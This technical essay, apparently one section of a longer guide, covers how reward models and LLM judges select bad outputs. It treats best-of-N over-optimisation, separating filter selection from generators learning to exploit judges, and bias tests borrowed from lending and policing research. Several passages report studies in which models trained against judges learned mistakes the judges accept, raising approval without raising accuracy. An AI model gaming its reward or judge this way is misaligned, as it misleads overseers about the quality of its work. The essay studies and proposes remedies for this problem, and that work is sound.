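The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Setting the two maximums equal gives the number of samples at which incorrect answers catch up:

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the second standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. The formula is a rough guide and doesn't give the exact peak, but it shows how a small change in the scores of bad outputs can decide whether a pipeline ever has the problem.

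Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. Correct answers scored higher on average, and the scores of incorrect answers were often more spread out, a combination that produces a decline.

Gui and colleagues show that normally distributed scoring errors never cause a decline if the errors are equally large for good and bad outputs. But they also find that best-of-N can become worse than a random choice when the errors are larger for bad outputs. In one such simulation, the score still ranked pairs of outputs correctly 83% of the time. So a reward model can have high accuracy on pairs, which developers often use to evaluate it, even when its highest scores are misleading.

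### How often it happens

The evidence from real reward models is mixed. Gui and colleagues analysed a public dataset with 32 answers per prompt from each of four generators, covering 13 reward models and five tasks. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was no worse than average. The exceptions were six of the 13 reward models on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. With three of these six, accuracy began to fall at the second sample and dropped by 8 to 17 percentage points in total. With a fourth, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two samples and had fallen 6 points by 32.

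In another experiment, Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K. None of the four reward models they tested showed a statistically clear decline when given both the question and the answer. One declined by 6 points on MATH-500 when given only the answer.

In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) grouped programs by reward score and measured how many in each group were correct. Their reward model was more reliable for high and low scores than for middle ones, the opposite of the opening example. They had trained it on programming answers from the same kind of generator, which may explain why it did better than the general-purpose reward models on MBPP+. But they drew only ten answers per problem, so we can infer little from the result about the top 1% of scores.

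In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested up to 512 answers per problem and found clear declines in accuracy. With a small generator, Llama 3.2 3B, and an older reward model, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to limit N. Gui and colleagues used half the prompts to find combinations whose top-scoring answers were worse than average and to choose a limit for them. They then tested the limit on the other half. For the six faulty combinations, this raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with best-of-32. Across all 65 combinations, the gain was only 0.9 points, because most didn't need a limit.

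Yano and colleagues propose a way to stop sampling early without labels. Their method fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores for each prompt, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops once it reaches the estimated n*. This saved computation and improved accuracy where over-optimisation occurred. But the method assumes that correct answers score higher on average, so it can't detect a filter that scores wrong ones higher throughout.

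Another approach is to follow the scores less closely. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) studies Soft Best-of-N, which chooses among the N outputs at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × score). At β = 0 the choice ignores the scores, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. The paper finds that this smoothing helps most when the reward model is poor. A version based on ranks raised accuracy on Gui and colleagues' six faulty combinations by 9.2 points, the same gain as limiting N.

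Yu and colleagues instead penalise unusual outputs, reasoning that a reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal signals on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and the method subtracts these errors from the score. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, and then the accuracy at N = 512.

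| Benchmark | Reward model | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, choosing the most typical answer worked better than combining typicality with the reward score. The reward model made the selection worse there, and the penalty only partly offset this.

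### Is best-of-N the best method?

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) argues that best-of-N is not in general the best way to use an imperfect reward model. The paper measures the reward model's error as the mean squared error on the generator's ordinary outputs. This average can be small even when the error on rare outputs is large. For example, an error of 0.5 on 1% of outputs and none on the rest gives a mean squared error of only 0.0025. If the best outputs are among that 1%, no method can reliably find them.

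Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how well any method can do, given this error and how often the generator produces high-quality outputs. Best-of-N reaches the limit only under strong assumptions and with the right N, and it gets worse when N is too large. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a form of rejection sampling that restrains the preference for high-scoring but rare outputs. It reaches the limit under weaker assumptions, and extra samples eventually have no effect rather than making the results worse.

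In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N than the earlier paper, which Block also co-wrote. They judge success by how often the chosen output beats an ordinary one in a direct comparison, and they judge the reward model by how often it gets such comparisons wrong. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and the earlier alternative can be much worse. They also note that in the earlier experiments, well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the more complicated method or needed fewer samples.

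The disagreement matters most for outputs with degrees of quality, such as essays. When outputs are simply right or wrong, best-of-N is optimal if N is well chosen, even according to the earlier analysis. According to both papers, too large an N can lower true quality, and Sriraman and Block propose a modified version of best-of-N to prevent this.

### Choosing N from labelled outputs

A developer can find the best N without running the pipeline separately for each value. If labellers grade K outputs per prompt, the output ranked j-th from the bottom by score would win best-of-N with probability

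C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose four outputs, from lowest score to highest, are bad, good, good and bad. The chance that the winner is good is 50% for N = 1 and N = 2, 25% for N = 3 and zero for N = 4. Averaging these chances over many prompts gives the whole curve, and a second set of prompts can confirm the chosen N. The curve stops at N = K, however, and Gui and colleagues prove that no pool of outputs can guarantee continued improvement beyond its own size. If 32 labelled answers per prompt show accuracy still rising, best-of-512 could nevertheless be worse than a random choice.

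## Separating the filter's choices from the generator's response

A filter may accept bad outputs because it chooses badly from whatever the generator produces, which is adverse selection. Or the generator may have learned to produce bad outputs that the filter accepts, which is the counterpart of moral hazard. The two problems need different fixes, but the acceptance records can be identical in both cases.

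### One record, two histories

Suppose a developer labels 1,000 outputs and finds that the filter accepts 320 of the 400 good ones (T = 0.80) and 540 of the 600 bad ones (F = 0.90), which makes it adverse. The generator may never have had contact with the filter, which happens to accept this generator's kind of mistake more often than its good outputs. Or perhaps the filter once accepted 320 of 400 good outputs but only 180 of 600 bad ones (F = 0.30). The developer then used its verdicts as a training reward, and the generator switched to mistakes that the filter misses, without making fewer mistakes overall. Both histories end with the same four counts, so labelling more of the current outputs can't distinguish them.

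Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, produced the same symptom through selection and through training. In one experiment, a language model wrote 16 programs for each problem and judged them without seeing the tests. With one program per problem, its approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. When it picked the one it judged best of the 16, the difference was 59 points, although the generator hadn't changed and the chosen programs were hardly better (29% passed, compared with 27%). In another experiment, a model trained on its own verdicts about its answers to GSM8K questions. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

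Lenders face the same ambiguity when borrowers default more often at higher interest rates. The high rates may have attracted riskier people or given the same people less reason to repay.

### An experiment with a South African lender

Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated the two explanations by changing the interest rate after people had agreed to borrow. They worked with a lender that made small loans, mostly for four months, at about 200% a year. In 2003 it mailed about 58,000 offers to former clients with good repayment records. The experiment had three random steps:

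1. Each letter advertised a random monthly interest rate, between 3.25% and the client's usual rate, which was at most 11.75%. About 5,000 people applied, and the lender approved 4,348.
2. Once the borrower had agreed to the advertised rate and the loan officer had approved the loan, a computer revealed the actual contract rate. For 41% of borrowers, it was lower than the advertised one.
3. After the paperwork was complete, 47% of borrowers learned that they would keep their contract rate on any new loans for a year if they repaid on time.

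In simplified form, this created five groups.

| Group | Advertised rate | Contract rate | Low rate promised on future loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | No |
| 2 | High | Low | Yes |
| 3 | High | Low | No |
| 4 | Low | Low | Yes |
| 5 | Low | Low | No |

To isolate selection, Karlan and Zinman compared groups 2 and 3 with groups 4 and 5. All four groups had low contract rates, but groups 2 and 3 had been willing to borrow at a high rate. If those two groups defaulted more, the high advertised rate must have attracted worse borrowers.

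To isolate behaviour, they compared people who had accepted the same advertised rate but then faced different terms. Group 1 owed more interest than group 3. Groups 2 and 3 owed the same interest, but only group 2 would lose a low-interest future loan by defaulting. Groups 4 and 5 differed from each other in the same way.

These comparisons work only if borrowers didn't anticipate the later terms. The evidence suggests they didn't, since neither applications nor approvals were related to the later rates, and nobody with an approved loan turned it down.

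The table shows the estimated effects on the share of loans in collection, which usually meant at least three months of missed payments. The average was 12%.

| Change | Effect, in percentage points | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of a low rate on future loans | −2.5 | 2.4 |
| Contract rate 1 point a month higher | +0.1 | 1.0 |
| Advertised rate 1 point a month higher | +0.7 | 1.0 |

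The promise reduced average default by 13% to 21% across three measures, which Karlan and Zinman use as a rough estimate of the share of default caused by moral hazard. The estimate reflects the response to one incentive, and a stronger one might have prevented more defaults. The contract rate itself had little clear effect.

Karlan and Zinman describe the evidence for hidden information, their term for selection, as weaker. A higher advertised rate went with more default in all eight versions of their analysis, but never significantly. The effect could still be large. The average discount in the experiment was 3.5 points a month, and increasing the advertised rate by that much would raise the share in collection by an estimated 2.5 points (interval about −1 to +6), which is as large as the effect of the promise. Selection might also be stronger among new customers, since the lender already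 knew how the clients in the experiment had repaid earlier loans. The lender also wrote to about 8,000 strangers, but only three responded.

### Crossing generators with filters

An AI developer can run a similar experiment by varying both the filter that a generator trains against and the filter that judges its outputs.

1. Keep a copy of the original generator. Train one copy against filter A, another against filter B and a third on trusted labels, using the same prompts and the same number of steps.
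2. Draw outputs from all four generators on new prompts, and label them by a standard independent of both filters.
3. Apply both filters to every output, without changing their thresholds, and calculate T − F for each combination.

The results might look like this, with filter A behaving as in the second history above:

| Generator | T − F for filter A | T − F for filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.50 | +0.40 |
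| Trained against A | −0.10 | +0.35 |
| Trained against B | +0.45 | −0.05 |
| Trained on trusted labels | +0.45 | +0.35 |

The top row measures selection alone, because the original generator has not adapted to either filter. Both filters select well from its outputs, and A does slightly better. A negative number in this row would mean that the filter was adverse from the start.

Comparing scores down a column isolates the generator's response, because the filter stays the same. Filter A's score falls by 0.60 when it is applied to the generator trained against it. Training on trusted labels lowers the score by only 0.05, perhaps because a better generator's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. The other 0.55 is therefore the generator's response to being rewarded by A. Filter B's score on the same outputs falls by 0.05, so the new mistakes exploit weaknesses specific to A.

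The same labels work for both filters, so this design needs four labelled samples instead of eight. With 1,000 labels per generator, the margin of error on the fall of 0.60 is about 0.07. That margin accounts only for which outputs were sampled, not for differences between training runs. When Zhou repeated the GSM8K experiment five times with Google's Gemma model, approval rose sharply in only three runs. A developer should therefore train several copies against each filter.

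If training is too expensive, the developer can instead describe filter A's criteria in one prompt and filter B's in another, and fill in the same table. This shows whether the generator can already satisfy a filter without improving its outputs, but not what it would learn from longer training.

The test can be run without trusted labels by comparing two judges during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the same responses every 20 steps with the judge that supplies the reward and a stronger judge from another model family. A fixed bias in either judge shifts its scores by a constant, so the gap between the two judges' scores is evidence that the generator is exploiting the training judge only if it widens. The gap will understate the exploitation if the generator finds mistakes that both judges score too highly.

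### What happens when generators train against filters

Zhou's experiment fills in much of the first two rows. Several judges scored the model's GSM8K answers from before and after it trained on its own verdicts. The training format suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers to approve.

| Judge | F before → after | T − F before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 0.65 → 0.91 | 0.31 → 0.06 |
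| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 → 0.77 | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.57 | 0.27 → 0.08 |

The model's own judge went from moderately useful to nearly useless, though it still did not accept worse answers than it rejected. About 28% of the answers it accepted before training were correct, compared with 21% afterwards. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, that approval stayed in line with accuracy, so the decline was a response to the judge's verdicts. Judges not used in training also lost much of their ability to tell good answers from bad. For the Llama judge, about half of that loss came from accepting fewer correct answers.

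In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K against various judges, in 12 combinations. Each judge's threshold initially let through 80% of correct answers. F started between 0.16 and 0.56 and ended between 0.47 and 0.99. Even an F of 0.99 doesn't prove that a judge became adverse, because T may have risen too.

Rewarding correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, while no judge produced a reliable gain. Neither kind of reward detectably improved the smaller model, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judges. The design therefore needs a generator trained on trusted labels.

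Wang also found that the better a judge had ranked the original answers, the less the generator exploited it (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). Testing how well a judge ranks answers before training therefore gives some warning of how much the generator will exploit it. A judge's size is a less reliable guide. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, F rose 37% of the way to 1 with a Qwen judge and 85% of the way with an OLMo judge.

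The timing of bad outputs is another clue. The share of bad outputs among those accepted should be high from the start and stay level if the filter has always chosen badly, but should rise if the generator is learning to exploit the filter.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used judges to check medical answers against lists of criteria. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that three stronger models all rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% with a weak training judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

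*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that the share of programs wrongly accepted by weak tests barely changed during training. In the first quarter of training in the main experiment, 14.5% of the programs that passed the weak tests failed a stronger set, compared with 15.2% in the last quarter. Untrained models already made most of the same recurring mistakes, so the weak tests were rewarding existing errors, and the models didn't learn to exploit the tests further. The study covers only small models and short programs. A fixed set of tests may also be harder to exploit than a judge that responds to how convincing an answer looks.

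### One verifier, two uses

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* measured the damage the same faulty verifier does when it selects answers and when it serves as a training reward. The selection test introduced earlier used 16,384 GSM8K answers, 32 per question, from a fixed generator with 1 billion parameters. For training, the verifier rewarded the same generator for 80 steps, and an exact checker then measured the generator's accuracy on 1,319 other questions.

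The study tested two degraded versions of the exact checker. One reversed the exact checker's verdicts at random, and the other checked only the format of the answer. The table shows accuracy and, in brackets, the share of the exact checker's gain that each degraded version kept. Where training has two figures, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier | Choosing the best of 32 | After training |
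|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 18.3% |
| Exact | 77.2% (100%) | 44.4% (100%) |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% (57%) | 42.1% and 45.9% (91% and 106%) |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% (14%) | (61% and 83%, on a different set of questions) |
| Format only | 21.3% (1%) | 26.0% and 22.5% (30% and 16%) |

Reversing 10% of verdicts removed almost half of the gain from selection but had no clear effect on training. Selection gets worse because a few wrongly accepted answers can outnumber the correct ones. If only one of 32 answers is correct, a perfect verifier always finds it. With 10% of verdicts reversed, about three wrong answers also pass, and a random choice among the accepted answers is correct only about 27% of the time.

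Training here averages over about 20,000 verdicts. If a share ε of them is reversed at random, a correct answer receives an average reward of 1 − ε and a wrong one receives ε, so correct answers still receive more as long as ε is below one half. The reversals shrink the gap between the two rewards, but the training method offsets much of this by comparing eight answers to the same question and rescaling the differences. The generator also can't exploit random reversals, because they don't make any type of wrong answer more likely than another to be accepted.

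The format check, by contrast, makes the same mistake every time. On the untrained model's answers, it accepted nearly all the correct ones and about 93% of the wrong ones. After training, 97% of answers had the right format, so the reward was near its maximum, but accuracy was far below that of the model trained with the exact checker.

How well a filter selects outputs is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it will do in training. The exact figures are less certain, because the study trained only one model with the exact checker and used different questions for selection and training. The result for random reversals may also be too optimistic for learned reward models, which tend to make systematic errors.

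### What each diagnosis implies for repair

For selection in lending, Karlan and Zinman recommend measures such as better screening, shared information about borrowers and loan guarantees. For moral hazard, they recommend stronger incentives to repay, such as cheaper future loans, and legal reforms on liability and the garnishing of wages.

If a filter chooses badly from the original generator's outputs, the developer should repair or replace the filter. This improves selection immediately, even among existing outputs. If the filter's mistakes vary from one run to the next, repeating the check also helps. Taking the majority of three independent verdicts cuts a 10% error rate to 2.8%.

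If the filter selects well from the original outputs but badly after the generator is trained against it, retraining the filter on the original outputs will not help. The developer can return to an earlier version of the generator, stop training sooner, or keep a separate filter for deciding what to release. Retraining the filter on the generator's new mistakes may also help, but training the generator further against that filter could produce other mistakes.

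Adding more judges of the same kind may not be enough. Zhou trained a model against three judges from different families, all of which had to approve an answer. The share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%.

A more successful fix was to have the judge solve the problem before comparing its answer with the generator's. When the training reward came from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the generator's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem, and on programming tasks the smallest judge did slightly worse when it had to commit to its own solution first.

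Repairing a filter may improve the measurements more than it improves the outputs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, training with weak tests gave rewards 8.4 points higher than training with stronger ones. But on new tasks, the models trained with the stronger tests were only 0.2 points better.

### What the design cannot separate

Karlan and Zinman's test of selection combines two kinds of hidden information. A high advertised rate may attract people whose finances are riskier, or people who already expect to make less effort to repay. The crossed design has a similar limit. If filter A becomes less accurate after training, the generator may have learned new mistakes, or it may be making some of its old ones more often. Suppose the filter accepts 1% of the original generator's wrong answers, and training raises this to 60%. The table will show a large response even if the original generator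 sometimes made every one of those mistakes. Drawing many more outputs from the original generator can help distinguish the two explanations, though rare mistakes may still not appear.

The design also can't detect a fault that the filter shares with the trusted labels. In one test by Mahmoud and colleagues, strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the lists of criteria, but preferred the original when they assessed each answer as a whole. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. Labels based on the same criteria would have counted the change as an improvement.

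Finally, developers may themselves select a generator that suits the filter, for example by trying 20 prompts or saved versions and keeping the one with the highest acceptance rate. In the table, the effect of this selection would appear as an effect of training. To avoid this, they should choose the version to test in advance, such as the one saved after a fixed number of steps.

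## Comparing the standards applied to different sources or by different reviewers

A filter can accept better outputs than it rejects overall and still be too lenient towards one model, topic or group of authors. For example, if a company runs answers from two generators through one filter, the filter may accept weaker answers from one generator than from the other. A similar problem arises when several reviewers share the work and some accept more than others.

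The filter's standard for a source is the lowest chance of being good that an output from that source can have and still be accepted. A filter that uses the same cut-off score for every source may still apply different standards, because an output that scores 0.7 may have a 60% chance of being good if it came from one model and an 80% chance if it came from another.

### The outcome test

Acceptance rates alone don't show whether standards differ. If a filter accepts 80% of model A's outputs and 60% of model B's, A may simply be better. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing the success rates of accepted cases instead. If a bank lends to minority applicants only when they are exceptionally creditworthy, those who get loans should repay more often than white borrowers. Similarly, if B's accepted outputs are worse than A's, the filter may be applying a lower standard to B. This outcome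 test needs labels only for accepted outputs.

The test has a well-known flaw. A standard determines the quality of the marginal outputs, but the test averages over all accepted ones, most of which may be far above the margin. Suppose a filter accepts any output with at least a 0.5 chance of being good. Half of A's outputs have a 0.55 chance and half have a 0.95 chance. For B, the split is 80 to 20. The filter accepts everything, and accepted quality is

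A: 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.75

B: 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.63

The outcome test suggests that the filter is lenient towards B, but the standard is the same. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

It can even hide leniency towards the other source. Suppose a tenth of A's outputs have only a 0.40 chance of being good, the rest are split evenly as before, and the filter accepts all of A's outputs. Then 71.5% of A's accepted outputs are good, still well above the figure for B, although the filter now applies the lower standard to A.

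Comparing acceptance rates as well as outcomes doesn't always reveal which group is held to a stricter standard. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) constructs two cases in which police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. In the first case, officers search red drivers who are at least 30% likely to be carrying contraband and blue drivers who are at least 35% likely, so they are biased against red drivers. In the second, the threshold is still 30% for red drivers but 25% for blue drivers, so the officers are biased against blue drivers even though all four rates are the same.

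### Estimating the thresholds

Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test to estimate the standards themselves. They assume that officers judge how likely a driver is to be carrying contraband, search if that probability exceeds a threshold for the driver's race, and find contraband with that probability. Within each group, the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 described by its mean and spread.

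Each combination of race and police department therefore has three unknowns (the mean, the spread and the threshold) but only two observed rates. To make the problem solvable, the model builds each mean and spread from one part that depends on race and another that depends on the department. With four races and 100 departments, the model then has 606 unknowns and 800 observed rates.

The table shows results for 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

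| Drivers | Share searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

A lower threshold means officers search on weaker evidence. The outcome test points to bias against Black, Hispanic and Asian drivers, because searches of white drivers succeed most often. The threshold test also points to bias against Black and Hispanic drivers, but it finds similar thresholds for Asian and white drivers.

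In Raleigh, the two tests give opposite results. Searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% compared with 13%), which suggests bias against white drivers. But the estimated threshold was lower for Black drivers (6% compared with 9%), which suggests bias against them. One likely reason for the difference is that stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband, and such searches usually succeed more often.

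*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) points out that the threshold test's result depends partly on the assumed form of the model, and that running the test takes considerable statistical knowledge. To use the test on a filter, a tester would need many combinations of generator and task, and would have to assume that the effects of generator and task combine in the same simple way.

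Jung and colleagues propose an alternative that suits developers who can label rejected outputs. A tester would

1. use every available feature, including the source, to estimate each output's chance of being good, based on labelled samples of accepted and rejected outputs;
2. compare acceptance rates between sources among outputs with similar estimated chances;
3. calculate how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to overturn the result.

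"Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact" analyzed 2.2 million stops of pedestrians in New York and found that police searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people with the same estimated risk of carrying one. The gaps were much larger than in an ordinary regression that controlled for every recorded feature. Controlling for features that influence decisions but barely predict risk can hide bias, just as controlling for length can hide a filter's preference for long answers.

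### Requiring two tests to agree

Gaebler and Goel (2024) offer a simpler remedy in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*. Under their robust outcome test, a tester concludes that the filter holds one source to a stricter standard only if it accepts a smaller share of that source's outputs and the ones it accepts are better. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. In the first example, the filter accepts everything from both sources, so a tester would correctly draw no conclusion from the difference between 75% and 63%.

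The guarantee depends on the monotone likelihood ratio property. Among outputs with the same chance of being good, the share that comes from source A rather than source B must rise throughout or fall throughout as that chance increases. The condition holds in the first example because, with equal numbers of outputs from A and B, A supplies 38% of those with a 0.55 chance of being good and 71% of those with a 0.95 chance.

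Under this condition, one source is better than the other at any common threshold, meaning that a larger share of its outputs pass and those that pass are at least as good. Suppose B has the lower acceptance rate and the higher accepted quality, but its standard is no stricter than A's. Then B can't be the better source, because its acceptance rate would be at least as high as A's. It can't be the worse source either, because its accepted quality would be no higher than A's. So B's standard must be stricter.

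The condition fails when one source is much easier to judge. Suppose 60% of source C's outputs have a 0.6 chance of being good and the rest 0.4, while 40% of source D's have a 0.95 chance and the rest 0.05. If the filter accepts outputs from either source when their chance of being good is above 0.5, it accepts 60% of C's outputs, of which 60% are good, and 40% of D's, of which 95% are good. The robust test would wrongly indicate that the filter holds D to a stricter standard. This could easily happen with AI outputs, since a filter may be nearly certain about code it can run but unsure about essays. As noted earlier, verifiers also catch far fewer of a strong model's errors than of a weak one's.

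The test also assumes that, within each source, better outputs are at least as likely to be accepted as worse ones. An adverse filter breaks this assumption. If a filter accepts many of A's outputs, and mostly the bad ones, the test may suggest that it is too lenient towards A. A developer who then raised the threshold for A could make the accepted outputs worse. Developers should therefore compare accepted with rejected outputs separately for each source before using this test.

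Gaebler and Goel found that the likelihood-ratio condition held approximately in data on lending, law school admissions, bail and policing. In simulations based on these data, the robust test was nearly always right when it was conclusive, while the ordinary outcome test often identified the wrong group as facing discrimination. They then analysed 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies. The robust test indicated a lower standard of evidence for searching Black people at 33 agencies and for searching Hispanic people at 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The ordinary test would have indicated bias against white people relative to Black people at about a third of the agencies.

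The robust test doesn't measure how far apart the standards are. It is also more often inconclusive when the sources differ greatly in quality, because the standards must then differ more before both rates indicate that the same source is held to the stricter one.

### Looking only at borderline cases

Another way to reduce infra-marginality is to leave out the clear acceptances. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) did this with papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews of accepted and rejected papers. Reviewers score each paper, and a senior reviewer called an area chair then decides whether to accept it. The study selected 10,416 submissions to the 2019 to 2025 conferences whose average scores were within half a standard deviation of the score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance.

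Among papers with equal scores, those without an author from a top-25 institution had acceptance rates 0.5 points lower in one part of the data and 1.6 points lower in the other. The gap was 3.4 points when a public preprint could reveal the authors' identities before the decision, and 0.2 points when there was no such preprint. The main gap did not pass a strict test that randomly shuffles the institution labels, so it could be due to chance, but a 2.8-point gap among the 2026 submissions did pass.

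An area chair may know more about a paper than its score shows, so this gap alone doesn't prove a higher standard. If area chairs held papers from less prestigious institutions to a higher standard, the accepted ones should later do better than other accepted papers with the same scores. The rejected ones should also do better than other rejected papers, because the stricter standard would have turned away some good work. Ibrahim and colleagues tested both predictions in 27 comparisons by institution, country and gender, using citations and other measures. None indicated that a group accepted less often was held to a higher standard. Papers from less prestigious institutions received fewer citations, whether accepted or rejected.

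The results by country show why acceptance rates matter. Accepted papers from countries that the study does not class as Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic received more citations than others with the same scores. Under the ordinary outcome test, this would be evidence that these papers faced a higher standard, but they also had a slightly higher acceptance rate.

Citations are a weak measure of quality here, because papers from well-known institutions may be cited more than equally good papers from elsewhere. The study adjusted for authors' earlier citations, but this may not remove the whole effect. The sample also included papers well away from the borderline between acceptance and rejection, with acceptance rates ranging from about 12% at the lowest scores to 86% at the highest.

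Outcome tests cannot detect a decision maker who uses a paper's origin as an accurate clue to its quality, because marginal papers from every group would then be equally good. A filter that recognises a model's style could use it in the same way. A developer who cares only about quality may not mind, but it would matter in a competition that is supposed to be blind.

Developers can label borderline outputs directly instead of waiting for citations. In the first example, if labellers grade 400 outputs from each source with scores just above the threshold, they should find that about 55% are good in both groups, with a margin of error of 7 points on the difference. A clear difference would mean that the same threshold applies different standards to the two sources. If an outside supplier doesn't reveal the scores, developers can get the same information by randomising the threshold separately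 for each source.

### Scores and ranked lists

Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, extend this comparison to the whole range of scores. They argue that candidates with the same score should have the same average outcome, regardless of group. Comparing outputs at the same score avoids infra-marginality because it doesn't average over different levels of quality.

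Some filters rank outputs but don't give scores that can be compared between prompts. For these, *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) provides a test that compares adjacent items in a list. If a system ranks outputs by their expected quality, an output from source A that is immediately above one from source B should be at least as good on average. If the lower output is better on average, swapping the two would improve the list, so the system is favouring A. Likewise, when B's output is immediately above A's, B's should be at least as good on average.

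They tried the test on a LinkedIn algorithm that decided whom to notify about job openings. An outcome was good if the person applied, and better if a recruiter also responded. For about 193,000 jobs, they ranked the top 11 people by the algorithm's score and compared the outcomes of people at adjacent ranks. When a woman was immediately above a man, the man had the better average outcome in all ten comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Men also did better when they were immediately above women. The algorithm was therefore ranking men too low. The test didn't use the scores themselves, but they confirmed this result, since men had better outcomes than women with the same score.

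To apply the test to best-of-N, a developer could use the reward model to rank eight answers to each prompt, some from model A and some from model B, and then label the answers in neighbouring pairs from different models as good or bad. Suppose that in 400 pairs where A's answer ranks above B's, 55% of A's answers and 65% of B's are good. The 10-point difference is larger than its margin of error of about 7 points, so the reward model is favouring A. With many ranks to compare, the developer should use a joint test or correct for multiple comparisons.

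A small bias can still go undetected, because a system that slightly favours A may put A's output on top mostly when that output is better. This problem shrinks as lists get longer and neighbouring outputs become more alike. When the outcome is clicks or sales, the tester must also adjust for the extra attention that higher positions attract, for example by randomising the order in an experiment.

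### Reviewers who differ in leniency

When several reviewers share a queue, the lenient ones accept outputs that strict ones would reject. If each output goes to a reviewer at random, the lenient reviewers' records can show the quality of the kind of outputs that the strict ones reject. This is most useful when outputs are labeled only if they are used, as with the selective labels described earlier.

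Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 outputs at random from the same queue.

| Reviewer | Accepted | Good among accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 900 | 720 (80%) | 100 |
| Strict | 600 | 540 (90%) | 400 |

Based on the strict reviewer's records alone, the base rate could be anywhere between 0.54 and 0.94. That range includes the accepted quality of 0.90, so the tester can't tell from these records whether the reviewer selects well. The lenient reviewer's records narrow the base rate to between 0.72 and 0.82, and the same range applies to the strict reviewer's outputs because outputs were assigned at random. Between 720 and 820 of the strict reviewer's 1,000 outputs were therefore good. The strict reviewer accepted 540 good outputs, so between 180 and 280 of the 400 rejected ones were good, or 45% to 70%. This shows that the strict reviewer's accepted outputs are better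 than the rejected ones, and the tester learned it without labeling any rejected outputs. Sampling error of 3 to 4 points doesn't change the conclusion.

We can't tell from the records whether the lenient reviewer selects well, because 0.80 is inside the narrower range. The check compares each reviewer with a more lenient one, so it can't be applied to the most lenient reviewer.

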